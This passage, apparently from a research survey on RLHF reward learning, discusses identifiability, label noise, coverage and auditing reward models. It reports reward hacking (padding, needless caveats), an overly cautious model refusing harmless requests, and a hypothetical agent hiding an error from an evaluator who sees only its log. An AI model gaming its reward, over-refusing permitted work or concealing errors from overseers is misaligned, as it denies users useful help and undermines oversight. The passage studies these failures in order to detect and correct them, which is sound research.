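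Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, which they trained with five known reward models in turn. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. With GPT-4 as the judge, policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons against policies trained on the true ones. The reconstructed rewards were therefore nearly sufficient to reproduce the original training.

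To look for hacking, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another network's internal activity into features that people may be able to interpret. The reward is approximately the sum of these features' contributions. They treated a feature as suspect if it raised the reward on known examples of hacking by at least two standard deviations more than it usually does. For a model that had learned to write excessively long answers, the suspect features included ones for restating points, adding unnecessary caveats and padding answers with lists.

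The combined contribution of the suspect features distinguished hacked from normal responses with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 across three kinds of hacking. The original reward and simple rules such as response length had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.79. Penalizing the suspect features in further training reduced an overly cautious model's refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

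Much of the information about the faults came from people, because the method requires about 100 to 500 labeled examples of hacking. The responses alone can show that RLHF made caveats more common, but not whether caveats are a fault. The labels help answer that for the kinds of hacking they cover, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less useful for unanticipated kinds. Detecting hacking successfully also doesn't prove that the features are the real cause. If padding and caveats always appear together, a reward that favors either will explain the same responses.

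### Choosing what to ask the model

An auditor can try to separate such explanations by choosing new prompts, much as Villin and colleagues choose new environments. For example, a reward that penalizes toxic meaning and one that penalizes offensive words may give similar scores to most ordinary text, but they give different scores to a politely worded threat or a history lesson that quotes a slur. Sampling many responses to prompts like these takes little effort and provides evidence that more samples from ordinary prompts would not.

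The new responses are harder to interpret if RLHF never included such prompts, because the formula linking the policy to the reward holds only where training has brought the policy close to its optimum. Suppose the reward model would have penalized polite threats, but the policy never produced any during training and so never learned to avoid them. An auditor would infer from the policy's responses that the reward neither favored nor penalized polite threats. The auditor would be wrong about the reward model but right to conclude that the policy might make such threats.

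## Whether the change of attention shows which constraint binds

Developers trained popular assistants without first working out which rewards their comparisons couldn't tell apart. That history suggests an argument:

1. The people who developed RLHF mostly ignored reward equivalence.
2. Their methods worked anyway.
3. The failures they met came from bad labels, too much optimization and poor coverage.
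4. Reward equivalence is therefore not a binding constraint on reward learning.

The argument has some merit, because people usually notice the problems that hold them back. But its premises are only partly true, and they support only a narrower conclusion.

### Practitioners solved the part they needed

Christiano et al. and Ouyang et al. both removed an arbitrary constant from their rewards, and direct preference optimization (DPO) depends on knowing which rewards are interchangeable. For single responses, this is most of the theory a developer needs. Liu et al. still discuss the issue briefly in their 2026 survey, since normalizing the reward resolves it.

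Researchers working on other tasks paid more attention to identifiability. Bou and colleagues call ambiguity the foundational challenge of inferring a language model's objective, and Patel and colleagues call it a long-standing one. Bou and colleagues also criticize earlier methods for returning a single, overconfident reward. Both groups published in 2025 and studied models that had been through RLHF, so interest in identifiability seems to depend more on the task than on the year.

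### What "worked" means

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter chat model on 14 preference datasets in turn. The best datasets raised its scores for truthfulness and for following instructions by more than 8 points each, but none made it noticeably better at factual questions. Training on votes from the 2024 Chatbot Arena dataset lowered its safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The researchers suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic responses, so the model may have learned the preferences in those votes well.

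A method can also predict labels accurately without learning what anyone wants. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotations range from those that express stable preferences, through those that express weak ones people partly form while answering, to those with no preference behind them. According to the paper, researchers don't yet have tools to tell where a given label falls.

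Developers may not mind if training doesn't recover the right reward. Lambert observes that the motivation for RLHF has shifted from matching an abstract notion of human preference toward making models more useful. A useful model is a success, but it's weak evidence that training recovered the right reward.

### Failures with more than one name

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons of simulated robot runs, labelled using a known reward. The reward models predicted new comparisons of the same kind very well, but the robots trained with these models performed badly.

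| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored these poor policies above the good ones, so the problem was in the rewards rather than the policy search.

In the feeding task, nearly all runs approached the patient's mouth from the front. Let $d$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimeters, with negative values for positions behind it. Rewards of $-d$ and $-|d|$ agree whenever the spoon is in front, but at 10 centimeters behind the mouth they are 10 and −10. The reward model learned something like $-d$, and the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the patient's head.

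A developer could reasonably call this poor coverage, because the comparisons included few runs behind the head. It also looks like overoptimization, because the policy left the region where the reward model was accurate. If the set of comparisons is fixed, it is also close to partial identifiability, because two very different rewards fit almost equally well. In the reaching task, though, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds slightly improved accuracy on new comparisons, so the data contained weak evidence against the wrong reward.

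Developers will call bias shared by labelers a labeling problem, but it is also an identifiability problem because it leaves several rewards compatible with the labels. Anyone who attributes failures to labels and coverage will therefore count some identifiability problems as evidence that identifiability was not the cause. Other failures are not identifiability problems. Random labeling errors average out, and a reward model that is too small can go wrong even when the data determine the reward.

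### Other reasons for the change of attention

When a model gives single responses, rewards that comparisons can't distinguish produce the same policy, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Chat developers could therefore ignore it, but this reasoning doesn't cover settings where indistinguishable rewards can produce different policies, such as the partly hidden work that Lang and colleagues studied.

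Overoptimization is also much easier to measure than ambiguity, because a large "gold" reward model can stand in for the true reward. Detecting ambiguity takes more work, such as training many reward models on the same labels, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, or testing a learned reward in a new setting. The standard gold-model experiment can't detect a bias that all annotators share, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition.

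Finally, theorists wanted to know when a method could guarantee a good reward, while developers wanted to improve their next model. Developers can therefore reasonably ignore a question that is still worth asking in theory.

These explanations weaken the inference but don't reverse it. Suppose someone starts out undecided about whether equivalence limits reward learning, and thinks developers would neglect it 90% of the time if it were harmless. If they think developers would neglect it only 10% of the time if it mattered, seeing the neglect should raise their credence that it is harmless from 50% to 90%. If they instead think developers would overlook a real problem 70% of the time, because it is hard to see, their credence should rise only to 56%.

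### Changing one thing at a time

A better test is to loosen one constraint, hold the others fixed and see whether the trained policy improves. Accuracy on held-out comparisons isn't enough, as the robot experiments show. The test also has to allow for interactions between constraints, because in the bound from Aouad and colleagues, the smaller of two quantities limits the gain, so loosening only the other achieves nothing.

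Ivison and colleagues used nearly this design for chat. They changed the data, the training algorithm, the reward model and the prompts in turn, and scored each policy on 11 benchmarks. PPO, in the table below, is the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF commonly uses with a separate reward model.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 56.8 |
| DPO, worst of the 14 datasets | 51.5 |
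| DPO, best dataset | 61.0 |
| DPO, best dataset, but with one overall rating per response instead of the average of several specific ratings | 60.3 |
| PPO, best dataset | 62.2 |
| PPO, reward model enlarged from 13 to 70 billion parameters | 62.8 |
| PPO, 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on more datasets | 61.6 |

The choice of dataset mattered most, with a range of 9.5 points. But the datasets differed in their prompts, responses, annotators and size, so that range can't be attributed to any single constraint. The comparison between overall and specific ratings comes closest to changing only the labels, and it showed a difference of 0.7 points.

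Training the smaller reward model on more datasets raised its score on a reward-model benchmark from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy got slightly worse. The larger reward model helped mainly with mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) also found only modest gains from larger reward models. Sampling more responses per prompt during training helped at first, but the benefit soon leveled off.

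### More comparisons or better ones

The number of comparisons alone rarely limits chat training. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, a dataset of 9,270 comparisons did about as well as one of 158,530. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set hardly improved a reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. Curation changes both which pairs remain and how they are labeled, so this result doesn't separate the effect of coverage from that of label quality. The result is also about a reward model, not a policy.

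*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) did train policies, including one on only the 10% of prompts for which predicted preferences varied most between pairs of responses. That policy won 37.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, compared with a peak of 36.5% for a policy trained on the full dataset. The difference is small, but training on the smaller dataset did not lower the win rate.

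New comparisons of the policy's own responses also seem to be more useful than old ones. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), online training achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than DPO did with a larger fixed dataset. This is fairly direct evidence that coverage was the binding constraint there, because the improvement came from using different pairs rather than more of them.

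### How much label errors matter

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, varied label errors while keeping the prompts and responses the same. They treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model's preferences as the true ones, corrupted between 5% and 50% of them, and then trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO.

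When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, an extra 10 percentage points of errors lowered the policy's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The researchers estimated that 20% to 40% of labels in real preference data are wrong, so some datasets may be close to the range where extra errors lower the win rate more sharply. A stronger KL penalty didn't reverse the decline and sometimes made it worse. Filtering out doubtful labels helped with some kinds of error.

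Their experiment also bears on equivalence. Some of the errors followed the Bradley–Terry model, so they were more common when two responses were close in quality. Others were random flips. In theory, only the first kind reveals the size of the gaps between rewards. But policies trained with either kind did about equally well at the same error rate. Information about gap sizes apparently made little difference, although a win rate measures only which response is better, not by how much.

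A test on the reward model alone can miss damage from label errors. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that randomly flipping labels hardly affected reward models' accuracy across a wide range of flip rates but made the models less confident. If annotators prefer one response 95% of the time and 30% of their labels are flipped, the labels favor that response only 68% of the time. The reward model still ranks the pair correctly, but it learns a reward gap of about 0.8 between the responses instead of 3. With the same β, the policy will favor the better response much less strongly.

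Better labels can matter a great deal when the old ones were systematically wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports training the same model twice, changing only the labels that determined its reward. On 50 questions labeled by physicians, the model trained on corrected labels averaged 51.9% and the other 38.4%. The labels were answers to clinical questions, not preferences. The two sets agreed much more often outside those 50 questions, so the average effect would be smaller.

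More accurate annotators don't always produce better policies. In *EditScore* (2025), a study of image editing, GPT-5 judged images more accurately than GPT-4.1 (75.5% against 70.5%). But the reward models trained on their labels were both about 64% accurate, and the policy trained with GPT-4.1's labels did slightly better. *EditScore* attributes this to the wider spread of scores from the GPT-4.1 reward model. A wider spread acts like a weaker KL penalty unless the training algorithm rescales the scores, so the comparison may have loosened two constraints at once.

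### When the limit moves

Which constraint binds can depend on the size of the policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) varied the policy from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and kept the same judge, a language model that reasoned before giving a verdict. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest were still near their best when training ended. A judge that is good enough for a small policy may therefore limit a large one. Alternatively, the larger policies may have changed more at each step, which would fit the 2022 finding that policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

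Tien and colleagues tested more constraints than most. For the itch-scratching robot, they increased the number of comparisons, enlarged the reward model, removed irrelevant inputs, used error-free labels and gave the reward model all the information it needed, but the robot still failed. Performance rose sharply only when they added one input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

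That input contained no new information, because the reward model could in principle have computed it from the other inputs, but it made the right reward easier to find. The way the reward model generalized from the data therefore limited the robot's performance, and neither more labels nor cleaner ones would have fixed that.

In a separate test on the feeding task, they hid whether food was still on the spoon. Success fell from 97% to 4%. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so only the reward model needed it.

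### The evidence outside chat

Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which evaluators see only part of the work. Changing only the assumed model of the evaluator fixed three of them, and the fourth failed because of remaining ambiguity about which return was correct. They also constructed an example in which some of the returns that fit the comparisons lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does. Correcting the model of the evaluator can therefore produce a worse policy than standard RLHF if the developer then picks one of those returns.

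When users differ, the most promising change is to collect another kind of data, such as the quality-bar labels Fang and colleagues used. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that infer a new person's reward from a few example comparisons, without retraining, and proves that response times can make that reward identifiable. If someone always prefers A to B, their choices don't show by how much, but a quick answer suggests a large gap. Kaufmann and colleagues found no benefit from response times in real annotations, so the proof may assume more regular behavior than people show.

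| Setting | Change that seems to help most | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat training | Better-chosen and better-judged comparisons | Several experiments with language models | A test that separates shared bias from poor coverage |
| Partly hidden agent work | A correct model of the evaluator's beliefs | Four simulated cases | Tests with people, and a comparison with showing evaluators more |
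| Diverse users | Another kind of label, such as a quality bar or a repeated question | Experiments with generated labels, and proofs | A comparison with spending the same money on ordinary labels |
| Reuse in new conditions | Data from several environments | Proofs and simulations | Tests with language models |
| Auditing | More evidence about the model, perhaps from new prompts | Small models with known rewards | Tests that vary only the evidence, on models with unknown objectives |

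For the first row of the table, it is reasonable to conclude that equivalence isn't the binding constraint, as long as "equivalence" means only the harmless offsets and not every case in which several rewards fit the data. In the other rows, the most promising changes mostly work by ruling out rewards that the original data allowed. But there is much less evidence for those rows, and no experiment in the table compares all the main constraints in one setting.

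### What researchers want to do next

In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse argues that experiments alone can't provide adequate assurance about very powerful systems. This case for theory doesn't depend on what limits chat models now. Skalse wants guarantees with explicit assumptions that other people can check, covering whether a method eventually finds a good reward, how much data it needs and which errors will remain.

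Inverse reinforcement learning gets special attention because ordinary behavior is far more plentiful than comparisons. If a roughly correct model of human behavior led to a roughly correct reward, developers could learn from all that behavior. Skalse thinks developers should probably give up on the method if small errors in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

The evidence on this is mixed. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, stress that none of the three standard models of behavior is robust to a wrong discount rate, which researchers often choose somewhat arbitrarily. Hong and colleagues found milder effects in simulations. Requiring worst-case guarantees may rule out a method that would usually work, but usually working is weak assurance for a system that could do great damage. Skalse also grants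 that the agenda doesn't address inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goal its designers specified, and that this may be the bigger problem.

Lang and Forré put more weight on modeling the evaluator. An evaluator may not see everything an AI did, or may be unable to judge what they see, as with a long mathematical proof. Collecting more labels from the same person doesn't solve either problem, but an approximately correct model of that person's beliefs might. Skalse and Abate argue that outside very narrow domains, no model of human behavior will ever be completely accurate.

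Supporters of better data can point to results that developers can use now. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the pairs that people fully verified made up only a few percent of the final training data but produced most of the improvement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues for testing whether annotations measure stable preferences before deciding how to combine them. Such tests are harder to interpret if labeling many examples changes an annotator's preferences, which Lambert lists as an open question. An annotator who gives a different answer the second time may then have changed preferences, rather than made a mistake or been indifferent.

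Better oversight can also remove the cause of ambiguity. Lang and colleagues hope their work will encourage researchers to let evaluators see the whole environment, and they mention combining a few labor-intensive, complete checks with many easier, partial ones. In their software example, a user who inspects the commands as well as the log can tell whether the agent hid an error, which no number of comparisons between logs would reveal. This works only while evaluators can understand what they see. For work that people can't judge even with full access, developers would need something like Lang and Forré's belief models, or help from other AI systems.
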